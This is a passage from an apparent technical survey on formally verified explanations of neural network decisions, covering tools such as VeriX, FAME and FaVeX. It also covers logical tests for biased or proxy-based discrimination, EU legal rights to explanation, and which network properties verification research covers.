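It may seem quicker to test every feature separately, on many processors, and free all those that pass. This doesn't work, because two features can each be harmless alone but change the decision together. The woman with a score of 3 and two years of experience is an example:

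| Features free to vary | Lowest output | Can the network reject? |
|---|---|---|
| score | 0.28 | no |
| sex | 0.88 | no |
| score and sex | −0.32 | yes, a man with a score of 1 |

With her experience, a woman would be accepted even with the lowest score, and a man would be accepted with her score, but a man with the lowest score would be rejected. Testing each feature separately is safe only for deciding which features to keep, because a feature that can change the decision by itself belongs to every explanation.

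FAME, the tool by Boumazouza and colleagues, can free features together because it adds up their effects. It first uses bound propagation to find a linear lower limit on the output. For the hiring network over its whole domain, this gives:

o ≥ 0.543x1 − 0.4x2 − 0.046x3 − 0.714

For this woman the right side is 0.82, so the total effect of the freed features can't exceed that. Lowering her score to 1 would add 1.09 to the total, changing her sex 0.40, and raising her experience to five years 0.14. Because the limit is linear, the effects of sex and experience sum to 0.54, and FAME can free both in one step. The score's effect is too large even by itself. The explanation is therefore {score}, which is also the smallest possible.

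Choosing as many features as possible within a budget is a knapsack problem. With two classes, we can solve it by taking features in order of how little of the budget they use. With ten classes, each feature draws on nine budgets, one for each rival class, and the selection must stay within all of them. This is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the feature whose largest share of any one budget is smallest. In a single round on four small networks, the greedy rule was about ten times as fast as an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about nine features larger on average.

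Sometimes the limit is too loose to free anything. The woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets an output of 0.12, but the formula above gives −0.31, so there is no budget to spend. FAME's remedy is to compute the limit on the assumption that only a few features change at once, and then to free no more than that number. If only one feature can change, the sum inside h2 lies between −0.2 and 1.8 instead of between −1.0 and 2.5, and the limit becomes:

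o ≥ 0.58x1 − 0.53x2 − 0.12x3 − 0.18

The budget is now 0.04. Freeing her score uses none of it because the score can only rise, while freeing sex would use 0.53 and freeing experience 0.24. FAME can therefore free the score, which leaves {sex, experience}, her only minimal explanation. In general, FAME recomputes the limits after each round and tries to free more features.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on the same four networks. FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per image and VeriX+ took 14 to 185. FAME's explanations were smaller on three of the networks and larger on the fourth, with 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+. FAME's explanations aren't necessarily minimal, because its bounds may be too loose to prove that a feature can safely vary. Running VeriX+ on the features FAME keeps can remove such features. For one digit network, this reduced the explanation from 122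 pixels to 114 but raised the time from 6 seconds to 34.

### Making each call easier

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) runs most of the calls on a smaller version of the network, in which intervals replace some neurons, as in Elboher and colleagues' checkable proofs. If a set of features is sufficient for the reduced network, it is also sufficient for the original. If it isn't, the tool looks for an input on which the reduced network might change its decision and runs the original network on it. If the original's decision changes, the feature being tested has to stay. Otherwise, the tool restores some neurons and tries again.

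Suppose we replace h2 in the hiring network and hold only a score of 5 fixed. Then h1 is at least 10 and h2 is at most 1.7, so the output is at least 2 − 1.7 = 0.3, which proves that {score} is sufficient. With a score of 3, the lower bound is 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9, which does not prove sufficiency. The tool might try a man with five years of experience as a counterexample, but the original network gives him 0.4 and accepts him. The tool would have to restore h2 to settle the question.

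In the experiments, the tool started with 10% of the neurons and added another 10% at each refinement. This cut the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, and the tool settled most pixels on the reduced networks. Explaining the prediction for a traffic sign still took nearly three hours.

FaVeX instead reuses work from one call to the next. Consecutive calls usually differ by a single free feature, so the same ReLU splits may be useful in both. FaVeX saves the splits from the last search and starts the next one from them. It also saves the input that came closest to changing the decision, and looks for a counterexample by varying only the new feature of that input.

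For the woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience, varying only the score gives a lowest output of 0.12, which occurs at her actual score. Keeping that score and changing only her sex gives −0.48, so FaVeX finds a counterexample without searching all combinations of score and sex.

Each idea's contribution is clearest on a traffic-sign network with 100 hidden neurons. Binary search alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing splits reduced this to 275 seconds, and the narrower search for counterexamples reduced it to 55. FaVeX also switches to testing features one by one when binary search stops being worthwhile, which reduced the time to 30 seconds. On much larger networks, reusing splits didn't help. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs, which makes a split from one call unlikely to help with the next.

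### When the verifier runs out of time

The deletion algorithm keeps any feature whose query times out, so a reader can't tell whether a kept feature matters or the verifier ran out of time. On the two large convolutional networks that De Palma and colleagues tested, the verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the standard explanations was there because of a timeout.

FaVeX can sort the features into three sets: invariants, which the verifier proves can all vary together without changing the decision; counterfactuals, for which it finds an input with a different decision; and unknowns, for which it does neither. In later calls, FaVeX lets the unknowns vary along with the invariants. This enlarges the region the verifier searches for a counterexample, so it finds one more often.

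De Palma and colleagues illustrate this on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features:

| Feature | Standard method | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | invariant |
| 6 | keep, counterexample | counterfactual |
| 7 | keep, timeout | unknown |
| 8 | free | counterfactual |
| 9 | keep, timeout | counterfactual |

The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}. FaVeX's is {6, 7, 8, 9}, which is larger but shows that only feature 7 is there because of a timeout. Holding the counterfactuals and unknowns fixed guarantees the prediction. If the verifier never runs out of time, there are no unknowns and the result is an ordinary minimal explanation.

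A counterfactual feature can help to change the decision, but perhaps only in combination with an unknown feature. De Palma and colleagues argue that the counterfactuals are clearly decisive for the outcome, but feature 8 is a reason for more caution. The standard method proved that feature 8 can vary together with features 1 to 5 without changing the decision, so a valid explanation can leave it out. Any counterexample that FaVeX found for feature 8 must also have changed feature 7.

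The new definition still makes a large practical difference. For digits on the larger of the two networks, the standard method took about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels, all of them due to timeouts. FaVeX's split took 74 minutes and returned 207 counterfactual pixels and 249 unknown ones.

### How far the methods have come

The table gives average results for selected networks. "Activations" are the units that apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and these units largely determine how hard a network is to verify.

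| Tool | Images | Network | Radius | Explanation size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | MNIST | fully connected, 3 layers | 0.05 | 181 | 175 seconds |
| VeriX | GTSRB | small convolutional | 0.005 | 357 | 14 minutes |
| Abstraction and refinement | MNIST | layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 204 | stopped at 100 seconds |
| Abstraction and refinement | CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.001 | 308 | stopped at 17 minutes |
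| VeriX+ | MNIST | 20 hidden neurons | 0.05 | 280 | 14 seconds |
| FAME | MNIST | 20 hidden neurons | 0.05 | 225 | 9 seconds |
| FAME | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-2B | 0.008 | 548 | 32 minutes |
| FaVeX | MNIST | 20 activations | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| FaVeX | MNIST | up to 24,600 activations | 0.25 | 255 (160 counterfactual) | 10 minutes |
| FaVeX | MNIST | up to 230,000 activations | 0.25 | 457 (207 counterfactual) | 74 minutes |
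| FaVeX | CIFAR-10 | 230,000 activations | 0.063 | 733 (467 counterfactual) | 109 minutes |

Only the rows for VeriX+ and FAME on MNIST are directly comparable, because they use the same network, radius and computer. The other rows vary widely in radius and in hardware, which ranges from a laptop-class processor to large graphics cards. FAME's averages for the small networks leave out images on which the network was robust, and those images would have had empty explanations. FaVeX's results for its largest network cover only three images from each collection.

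FaVeX's large networks were also easier to verify than most because their developers had trained them to be provably robust. The largest has 17.2 million parameters, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

The ResNet result needs an even stronger qualification, because FAME's full procedure freed fewer pixels than repeated refinement alone. ResNet-2B is a compact version of a common type of image classifier in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. In a single round, FAME freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the initial bounds were too loose. Repeated refinement raised this to 476, which leaves the explanation of 548 pixels in the table. The full procedure adds a final pass meant to free still more pixels, but it freed only 241 in total. That would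 leave an explanation of 783 pixels, about three quarters of the image. Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain why the full procedure freed fewer.

Wu and colleagues also explained large networks by giving up minimality. Using bound propagation instead of a complete verifier, VeriX could explain a traffic-sign classifier with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours per image. On their small digit network, the same substitution increased the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331.

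### Regions and single alternatives

A sufficient explanation fixes features at exact values, which can make it narrower than necessary. Space explanations, introduced in 2025, instead describe a whole region of inputs that get the same decision. For the woman with a score of 3 and two years of experience, {score} covers only applicants with a score of exactly 3. But the hiring network accepts everyone, of either sex, who satisfies:

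0.6x1 − 0.16x3 > 0.6

This region contains 44 of the 60 possible applicants, compared with 12 who have a score of 3. It also shows how the features trade off, since an applicant with one more year of experience needs a score about 0.27 points higher to stay in the region.

Such regions come from logical interpolation. Suppose a solver has proved that "the applicant has a score of 3" contradicts "the network rejects the applicant". An interpolant is a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second and involves only what the two share, here the applicant's features. It therefore describes a region that contains everyone with a score of 3 and nobody whom the network rejects. The solver can extract the interpolant from the proof, and different extraction methods give larger or smaller regions. The method is hard to apply to large networks because it needs a full proof. An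 inequality with hundreds of terms would also be harder to read than a list of features.

An explanation can also target one alternative class, such as why the network classifies a digit as a 1 rather than an 8. The features then only have to guarantee that the score for 1 stays above the score for 8. Any ordinary sufficient explanation also guarantees this, so the smallest targeted explanation is never larger than the smallest ordinary one. It is also easier to compute. In FAME's knapsack problem, a single alternative class leaves a single budget, so taking the features that use the least of it first is optimal. The drawback is that changing the other features could still lead the network to choose a different class, such as 7.

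Wu and colleagues show something similar without a separate method. For each pixel in an explanation, VeriX finds an input that the network classifies differently. Sorting the pixels of a handwritten 1 by the new class shows which ones help rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

### Are the explanations useful?

The clearest advantage of formal explanations is that they are true, though a true explanation can still tell people little. Bassan and colleagues checked explanations from Anchors for 100 images from each of three datasets. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10.

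The most obvious problem with the explanations is their size. FaVeX's explanations for the large CIFAR-10 network cover 72% of the image on average. Knowing that the network's answer is safe as long as those pixels stay the same doesn't reveal much about what it responds to. De Palma and colleagues reply that readers should concentrate on the counterfactual pixels, which suggest a recognisable change of shape in one of their digit images. On CIFAR-10, though, the counterfactual pixels alone cover 46% of the image.

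A large explanation can still be informative about the network. In the explanation of a handwritten 2, VeriX included black background pixels as well as the white stroke, because turning some of them white would change the network's prediction to a different digit. This correctly shows that the network relies on where there is no ink, though it may look untidy to a person who expects only the stroke. VeriX+ also uses explanations to detect wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't require anyone to find the highlighted pixels meaningful.

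One prediction can have many valid explanations, which is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues explained each of ten digits with 100 random orders and got explanations of many different sizes. In principle, the number of explanations can be very large. If a network gives a favourable answer whenever at least 10 of 20 yes-or-no features are present, someone who has all 20 has 184,756 minimal explanations, one for every choice of 10 features.

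Wu and colleagues suggest size as a rough guide to which explanations are more trustworthy, because the smaller ones in their experiments also looked more sensible. Boumazouza and colleagues go further and call a smaller explanation strictly better, provided it is sufficient. A smaller explanation is easier to read, but {score} is no truer than {sex, experience} for the woman with a score of 3. Showing only {score} hides a second reason that was also enough for her acceptance. A tool could make its output less arbitrary by separately listing each feature that can change the decision by itself, since these features appear in every explanation.

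The choice of radius is also partly arbitrary. For one MNIST network, Bassan and colleagues found that raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219, and nothing about the digits determines which radius is right. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB because it is common in verification benchmarks, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network wasn't very robust. Boumazouza and colleagues kept VeriX+'s radii to compare the tools. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but a user can't learn from them which changes to the image matter in practice.

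The radius also makes it misleading to compare networks by the size of their explanations. A more robust network has smaller explanations at a given radius, even if its reasons are no easier to understand. An explanation can even be empty. Wu and colleagues describe a handwritten 0 for which no pixel matters at a radius of 0.01.

Their answer is to show a range of radii at once, with colours marking how far each pixel can vary before the guarantee fails. Sometimes the application also suggests a radius. Wu and colleagues explained a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway, using images from a camera on the wing. They used a radius of 0.05, which they relate to changes in brightness caused by the weather. The explanations included the painted lines and an area at the bottom of the image that sometimes had no line, apparently because the network had to check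 whether one was there. An engineer could use this to decide which conditions to test next, though it would be of little use to a passenger.

The evidence that people benefit from the explanations is indirect. Bassan and colleagues measured how much of each traffic-sign explanation lay within the part of the image that human annotators had marked as the sign. The figure was 93% for their method and 60% for Anchors. This suggests that the explanations usually point to the right object, but the measure is an imperfect test of quality because if a network relied on the background, an accurate explanation would include the background and score low.

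The evaluations of VeriX, FAME, FaVeX and the abstraction method had no human participants. Researchers could test usefulness directly by showing people an explanation and asking them to predict how the network would respond to a changed image. If the change affects only free pixels and stays within the radius, the class can't change, so people could answer from the explanation alone. But they may be more interested in what happens when a highlighted pixel changes, which they can't predict from a sufficient explanation alone. They would also need the counterexamples that the verifier found during the search for the explanation.

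## Can a formal explanation show that a decision was discriminatory?

Finding "sex" in one explanation of a decision doesn't prove discrimination, because the decision may have another explanation without it. If every combination of features is possible, we can tell whether the decision depended on a protected attribute by checking all its minimal sufficient explanations. In real data many combinations are impossible, so this check produces both false alarms and false passes.

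### When every explanation contains a protected attribute

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change the decision. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its minimal sufficient explanations contains at least one protected feature.

The proof has two cases. If some explanation contains no protected feature, changing the person's protected features doesn't affect anything in that explanation, so the decision stays the same and isn't biased. If every minimal explanation contains a protected feature, the unprotected features can't be sufficient even all together, because we could then drop the unnecessary ones and get a minimal explanation with no protected feature. So a person with the same unprotected features but different protected ones could get a different decision, which makes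 the decision biased.

For the hiring network, we can compare this criterion with a flip test, which changes only the applicant's sex:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient explanations | Decision with the other sex | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, score 1, 3 years | accept | {sex, experience} | reject | yes |
| Woman, score 5, 5 years | accept | {score} | accept | no |
| Woman, score 3, 2 years | accept | {score}; {sex, experience} | accept | no |
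| Man, score 2, 4 years | reject | {score, sex, experience} | accept | yes |

If we saw only the explanation {sex, experience} for the woman with a score of 3, we would wrongly suspect discrimination. We can avoid this by freeing all the protected features together at the start of the deletion algorithm. If freeing them can't change the decision, the final explanation won't contain any of them; otherwise, every explanation must contain at least one.

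However, that opening query is the flip test, so you don't need a formal explanation to find out whether one decision was biased in this sense. The explanation also shows what else mattered. For the woman with a score of 1, for example, being female was enough for acceptance only when combined with three years of experience.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) gives an equivalent test, under which a decision is biased exactly when one of its contrastive explanations consists only of protected features. For the rejected man, {sex} is such an explanation, which is close to how he might phrase his complaint.

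Flipping one attribute at a time can miss bias when several attributes are protected. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also pass the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. His two explanations are {grades, sex} and {grades, hometown}. If sex and hometown are both protected, the decision is biased, because a woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result would be rejected. Changing only Bob's sex or only his hometown would still leave him admitted.

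An explanation of an unbiased decision can also reveal that the classifier makes a biased decision about someone else. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier makes a biased decision about someone exactly when at least one minimal explanation, of any decision, contains a protected feature. The hiring network's decision about the woman with a score of 3 is unbiased, but one of her explanations is {sex, experience}. Since that set is minimal, two years of experience alone doesn't guarantee acceptance, so the network must reject some man with two years of experience while accepting the corresponding woman. The man and woman with a score of 1 are such a pair.

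The man with a score of 3 and two years of experience is also accepted, but his only explanation is {score}, while the woman has a second one. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this procedural bias, meaning that a model reaches its decisions in different ways for different groups even when their outcomes are equal.

We can find every biased decision at once by analyzing the whole classifier instead of one person's decision. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) uses universal quantification, which removes a feature by keeping only the inputs that are accepted whatever that feature's value. Applying it to sex in the hiring network reduces the 50 accepted applicants to 44, removing the six women whose acceptance depended on their sex. The operation is fast for classifiers in certain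 logical forms, but converting a neural network into such a form can be very slow.

All of this requires explanations that hold over the whole domain. If they only have to hold within a radius below 1 of the input, the hiring network's minimal explanations never contain sex, so every decision would pass.

### When some combinations are impossible

Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that the test can go wrong in either direction if it includes people who can't exist. In one of their examples, a company's data have separate yes-or-no features for "male" and "female", and everyone in the company is exactly one of the two. A trained model awards a bonus according to this rule:

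(male and met goals) or (female and met goals)

Every man or woman who met their goals gets the bonus, so the rule is fair. But if we change a man's "male" value from yes to no and leave "female" at no, he loses the bonus. The explanation of his bonus is therefore {male, met goals}, which contains a protected feature. If we exclude employees who are neither male nor female, the explanation is just {met goals}.

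This problem can arise in practice because programmers routinely represent a category such as race or marital status with one yes-or-no input per value. A verifier that doesn't require exactly one of these inputs to be "yes" can report discrimination against people who couldn't exist.

Their adoption example goes wrong in the other direction. An agency considers whether each parent is the same race as the child, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Cooper and Bousdira assume that matching parents to the child's race is legitimate but that penalising mixed-race couples is not, so they treat only the comparison between the parents as protected. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but the parents match each other.

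If two of the three comparisons give "same", the third must as well. That leaves five possible cases:

| Child and parent 1 | Child and parent 2 | Parent 1 and parent 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | approve |
| same | different | different | refuse |
| different | same | different | refuse |
| different | different | same | approve |
| different | different | different | refuse |

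The agency approves a couple exactly when the parents are the same race. But if we ignore the constraint, the only explanation for approving the couple in the top row is that both parents match the child, which looks fair.

Restricting the test to possible cases isn't quite enough to correct this, because matching the child on both sides still guarantees approval. Cooper and Bousdira therefore also discard an explanation if another one applies to all the same cases and more. The match with the child covers only the top row, whereas the match between the parents covers both approved rows, so only the unfair explanation is left.

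The harm from ignoring constraints depends on which features they connect. Cooper and Bousdira prove that constraints among unprotected features alone never affect whether a decision has a fair explanation. Ignoring constraints among protected features alone, as in the bonus example, can cause false alarms about this but not false passes. The adoption rule could pass falsely only because its constraint links a protected feature to unprotected ones.

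### Three definitions of a fair classifier

Cooper and Bousdira call an explanation fair if it contains no protected feature, and they compare three requirements for a whole classifier:

- **Constrained unawareness:** any two possible people with the same unprotected features get the same decision.
- **Existential fairness:** every decision has at least one fair explanation.
- **Universal fairness:** every explanation of every decision is fair.

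Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness. If no constraint links protected and unprotected features, the three are equivalent. Otherwise they can come apart:

| Rule | Constrained unawareness | Existential fairness | Universal fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for meeting goals | yes | yes | yes |
| Adoption if the parents match each other | no | no | no |
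| Adoption if both parents match the child | yes | yes | no |
| Adoption if at least one parent matches the child | yes | yes | yes |
| Home working after parental leave | yes | no | no |

A rule that both parents must match the child's race fails universal fairness because it rules out every mixed-race couple. Being mixed-race is then a sufficient explanation for why a couple was refused, even though the rule never compares the parents with each other.

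The home-working rule also never mentions sex, the protected feature. Employees may work from home if they recently took parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. In this company, women who give birth must take both kinds of leave, and part-time men can't take both. So among part-time employees who took leave, the rule lets every man work from home but no woman. It satisfies constrained unawareness because no man and woman with the same record of leave and part-time work get different decisions.

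The stronger definitions are much harder to check. A single solver call can settle constrained unawareness, although that call may be slow. For existential fairness, Cooper and Bousdira's best upper bound is the class Π₄ᴾ, whose problems can involve four alternating layers of "for all" and "there is", compared with two for finding a minimum explanation. They concede that this makes the definitions difficult to apply in practice, but they offer a shortcut. If someone's unprotected features don't reveal any of their protected ones, the easier test is enough to establish that the decision has a fair explanation. Only people whose data contain a proxy for a protected feature need the harder test.

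### Proxies and people who don't exist

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a proxy in terms of background knowledge, a list of constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature is a proxy for a protected attribute if, in some circumstances, learning its value lets us infer the attribute when we couldn't before. The circumstances can include the values of other features, so two features that reveal nothing about someone's sex separately may reveal it together.

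They prove that whenever a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one counts as biased under the flip test. The proof starts with an unbiased model and a real person whose sex follows from their other features. Changing only that person's sex produces someone who can't exist. Reversing the model's decision about only this impossible person makes the model biased under the flip test, but leaves its decisions about real people unchanged.

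Suppose that men apply to the hiring network only if their interview score is at least 3, and that a second version of the network treats everyone as a woman. Both versions accept every man who applies, and they make the same decision about each woman. Yet the original fails the flip test, because it would reject a man with a score of 1 and three years of experience, while the modified version passes. The test results differ only because of men who never apply.

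The same weakness can let a discriminatory decision pass. A network that never receives the protected attribute passes the flip test, and it also passes Darwiche and Hirth's test because no explanation can contain a feature that isn't an input.

Suppose we replace the hiring network's input for sex with one for military service, in a country where all men serve and no women do. The weights and every decision stay the same, so the network still accepts the woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience and rejects the man with the same record. But the explanation for her acceptance changes from {sex, experience} to {service, experience}, which contains no protected attribute. A global proof would now certify the network as completely fair in the strict sense. Comparing acceptance rates would still reveal the difference between men and women, because neither group's rate has changed.

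Sonna and Grastien address this by calling an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but applies only to real people who have the same value of that attribute. A decision counts as biased if each of its explanations either contains the attribute or is such a factor. The military-service network fails this test because, in her case, {service, experience} applies only to women.

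Cooper and Bousdira's definitions handle this proxy less well. If we add the constraint that service and being male always coincide, {service, experience} and {sex, experience} apply to exactly the same people. Neither rules out the other as an explanation, so the decision still has a fair one, {service, experience}. The network therefore passes existential fairness and fails only universal fairness.

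Even a universally fair decision can rely on a proxy. Suppose only men do military service, but not all of them do, and an employer rejects everyone who has served. Service explains every decision and always covers at least as many people as sex does, so all the explanations are fair by Cooper and Bousdira's definition. Under Sonna and Grastien's definition, the rejections are biased because the explanation applies only to men. Whether the rule is discriminatory depends on whether the employer has a good reason for it, which neither definition considers.

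### Can more information repair the test?

Known constraints are the easiest remedy to defend when they follow from how the data are encoded. For example, every fairness verifier should require that a person has exactly one marital status, which it can do by adding one condition to an ordinary query. Constraints learned from data are much less certain. In a simplified version of the German Credit data, Sonna and Grastien find no single woman who wants a car loan, and they treat such an applicant as impossible, even though single women do buy cars and could apply for a loan.

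They use this constraint to examine an applicant called Yahya, whom a small network rates as a good credit risk. His explanation consists of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. It doesn't mention his sex, but within the data it can apply only to men because he is single and wants a car. Sonna and Grastien conclude that his decision is biased. However, their definition requires every explanation of a decision to be biased, and they give only one. A detailed explanation may also fit only men by chance, since few people in a small data set will share five of Yahya's features.

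Logical constraints also don't cover ordinary correlations. A postcode might indicate someone's race with 90% accuracy, which is enough for serious discrimination but doesn't establish anyone's race with certainty. In the military-service example, one man with three years of experience who hadn't served would stop the accepted woman's explanation from counting as proxy discrimination, even though the network would treat everyone else exactly as before.

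A causal model can cover such partial influences. Cooper and Bousdira adapt Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness into a purely logical condition, under which a classifier may use only features that the protected attributes do not influence, directly or through other features. This condition excludes maternity leave, which depends on sex, but not employment, which is only a requirement for taking that leave. If we instead protected every feature that a constraint links to sex, we would have to protect employment too.

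The condition may exclude too much, because sex can influence experience, which most employers would want to consider. Some researchers therefore permit "resolving variables", features through which an influence is acceptable. Cooper and Bousdira let experts in each field choose these variables. The causal model is also an assumption, and examining the network's weights can't confirm it.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that judging whether explanations are fair requires causal assumptions, however much observational data is available. They also argue that explainers can't certify that a decision process is fair if they only query the model from outside, and they cite demonstrations that models can be built to hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Formal explanations are harder to manipulate in this way because they follow from the network's actual weights, but they are no better at establishing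 whether a postcode stands in for race.

Sonna and Grastien's other proposal is based on aptitude, the quality a decision is supposed to reward. Equally able women and men may have different records, so they use a mapping to translate an explanation for one group into its counterpart for the other. They map Yahya's explanation to that of a woman with the same age, savings and loan duration who isn't single. The network rates her as a good risk too, so they judge the decision about him fair, even though they also call it biased. They conclude that fairness sometimes requires using a protected attribute or its proxies.

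This is a reasonable way to allow for unequal circumstances, but the mapping determines the verdict. Sonna and Grastien offer no evidence that a single man borrowing for a car is as creditworthy as that woman. A lender who could choose the mapping could justify almost any difference. Dwork and colleagues' definition raises a similar problem, because it requires choosing a distance between individuals. In both cases, someone other than the lender would have to make the choice.

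### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the GDPR mentions an explanation only in a non-binding recital. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive uses similar language, so its meaning also matters to lenders.

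In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the right exists. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The assessment firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

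The Court ruled that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept information about how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

A contrastive explanation seems well suited to challenging a decision. The hiring network's owner could give the rejected man with a score of 2 his three contrastive explanations, each a single change that would have got him accepted. These would be accurate, short and useful to him. A sufficient explanation seems less suitable because it doesn't show what would have changed the result. Either kind would be hard to call concise if it listed hundreds of features.

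The ruling also requires a firm that claims a trade secret to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An authority that received the network's weights this way could run a verifier itself.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision with significant effects relies on a high-risk system, a category that includes systems used in hiring. Under Article 86, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment in July postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but the rules for classifying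 a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear how useful the right is before December 2027.

The same amendment makes it easier to look for proxies, which usually requires data on the protected attribute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers and users of any AI system may now process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment doesn't require them to.

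Disparate impact rules cover practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody uses the protected attribute. An executive order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority for US federal agencies, but it could not repeal the Civil Rights Act's rule for employment. An explanation of one decision can't establish or rule out a disparate impact. For example, if all records are equally common, the military-service version of the hiring network breaks the 80% rule just as the original does, although none of its explanations mentions sex.

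No study discussed here shows that a formal explanation satisfies any of these duties. Sonna and Grastien mention the GDPR's right to an explanation as a motivation, but they don't test their explanations against it. The Court's ruling allows contrastive explanations, but it doesn't mention formal methods or require an explanation to come with a proof.

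## Which properties have hardly been verified?

Verification research pays little attention to fairness and formal explanations, and even less to some other properties. A lender might want proof that a higher income never lowers a credit score, or that compressing a network for cheaper hardware doesn't change its decisions. Verifiers can already check some of these properties, mostly for small networks, but others are hard even to define precisely.

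### How large is the imbalance?

The clearest count comes from the annual verification competition, which in 2026 had 3,618 queries in 30 sets. The table sorts the sets by property, using the descriptions from Ladner and colleagues or, where a set has no description, its name and application.

| Property | Sets | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 12 | 2,377 |
| Required behaviour of controllers, power systems and image generators | 7 | 478 |
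| Error limits and monotonicity in database and video-streaming software | 1 | 194 |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 |
| Local robustness mixed with other properties | 2 | 182 |
| Monotonicity of collision-avoidance networks | 1 | 50 |
| Comparison of collision-avoidance networks | 1 | 50 |
| Unclear | 3 | 95 |

Local robustness accounts for at least 66% of the queries. One set about sentences contributes 1,080 queries, and without it the share falls to 51%. If we count sets instead of queries, the share is 40%. None of the sets appears to concern fairness. The mix can change quickly, since the competition had only 25 sets a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

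Researchers' descriptions suggest a stronger imbalance, but they are judgements rather than counts. Boetius and Leue wrote in 2023 that current approaches "almost exclusively" cover small regions around known inputs. Xie, Kersting and Neider report in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that a 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues had already listed nine kinds of property, including monotonicity and fairness. Vidal and Ferry's 2026 survey has a section each on explainability, fairness, robustness and privacy. However, the survey covers optimisation in general, and much of that work trains or audits models without proving anything about a neural network.

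### One language for many properties

Many of the neglected properties are hyperproperties, like fairness. Boetius and Leue turn them into ordinary queries with the same pair of auxiliary networks that they use for fairness. The first, net_In, converts one list of numbers into a group of inputs to compare. Copies of the network under test process these inputs. The second, net_Sat, takes all the inputs and outputs and computes a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the group satisfies the property. The verifier then has to prove:

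net_Sat(inputs, outputs) ≥ 0, for every list of numbers in a given box

| Property | What net_In produces | What net_Sat computes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited change in output | an input and a second one within distance δ | ε minus the largest difference between the outputs |
| Monotonicity | two inputs, with the chosen feature at least as high in the second | the second output minus the first |
| Strict individual fairness | every version of one person | whether all the classes agree |

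Boetius and Leue build the auxiliary networks from exact formulas such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b rather than training them, so these networks add no error. Since net_Sat can be any network, it could even contain a second trained network to compare with the first. The method can express these properties, but checking them remains computationally demanding, and Boetius and Leue say that specialised techniques are still needed.

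The competition's query format was a separate obstacle. Version 1.0 assumed one network with a single input and a single output, so to check a property involving several copies of a network, researchers had to merge them into one large network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging stops a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies. It also means the verified file is not the one people run. Version 2.0 lets a query name several networks and declare that two of them are identical, or have the same structure with different weights.

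### Global robustness

Global robustness extends local robustness to the whole domain. For a classifier M and a distance δ, the plain definition is:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then M(x) = M(x′), for all x and x′

Only a network that gives every input the same class can satisfy global robustness on a continuous domain, so researchers have proposed several weaker versions. One limits how much the numerical output can change. Another adds a class meaning "not robust here" and exempts any pair of nearby inputs in which at least one gets that class. Athavale and colleagues instead exempt pairs in which the network is confident about neither input.

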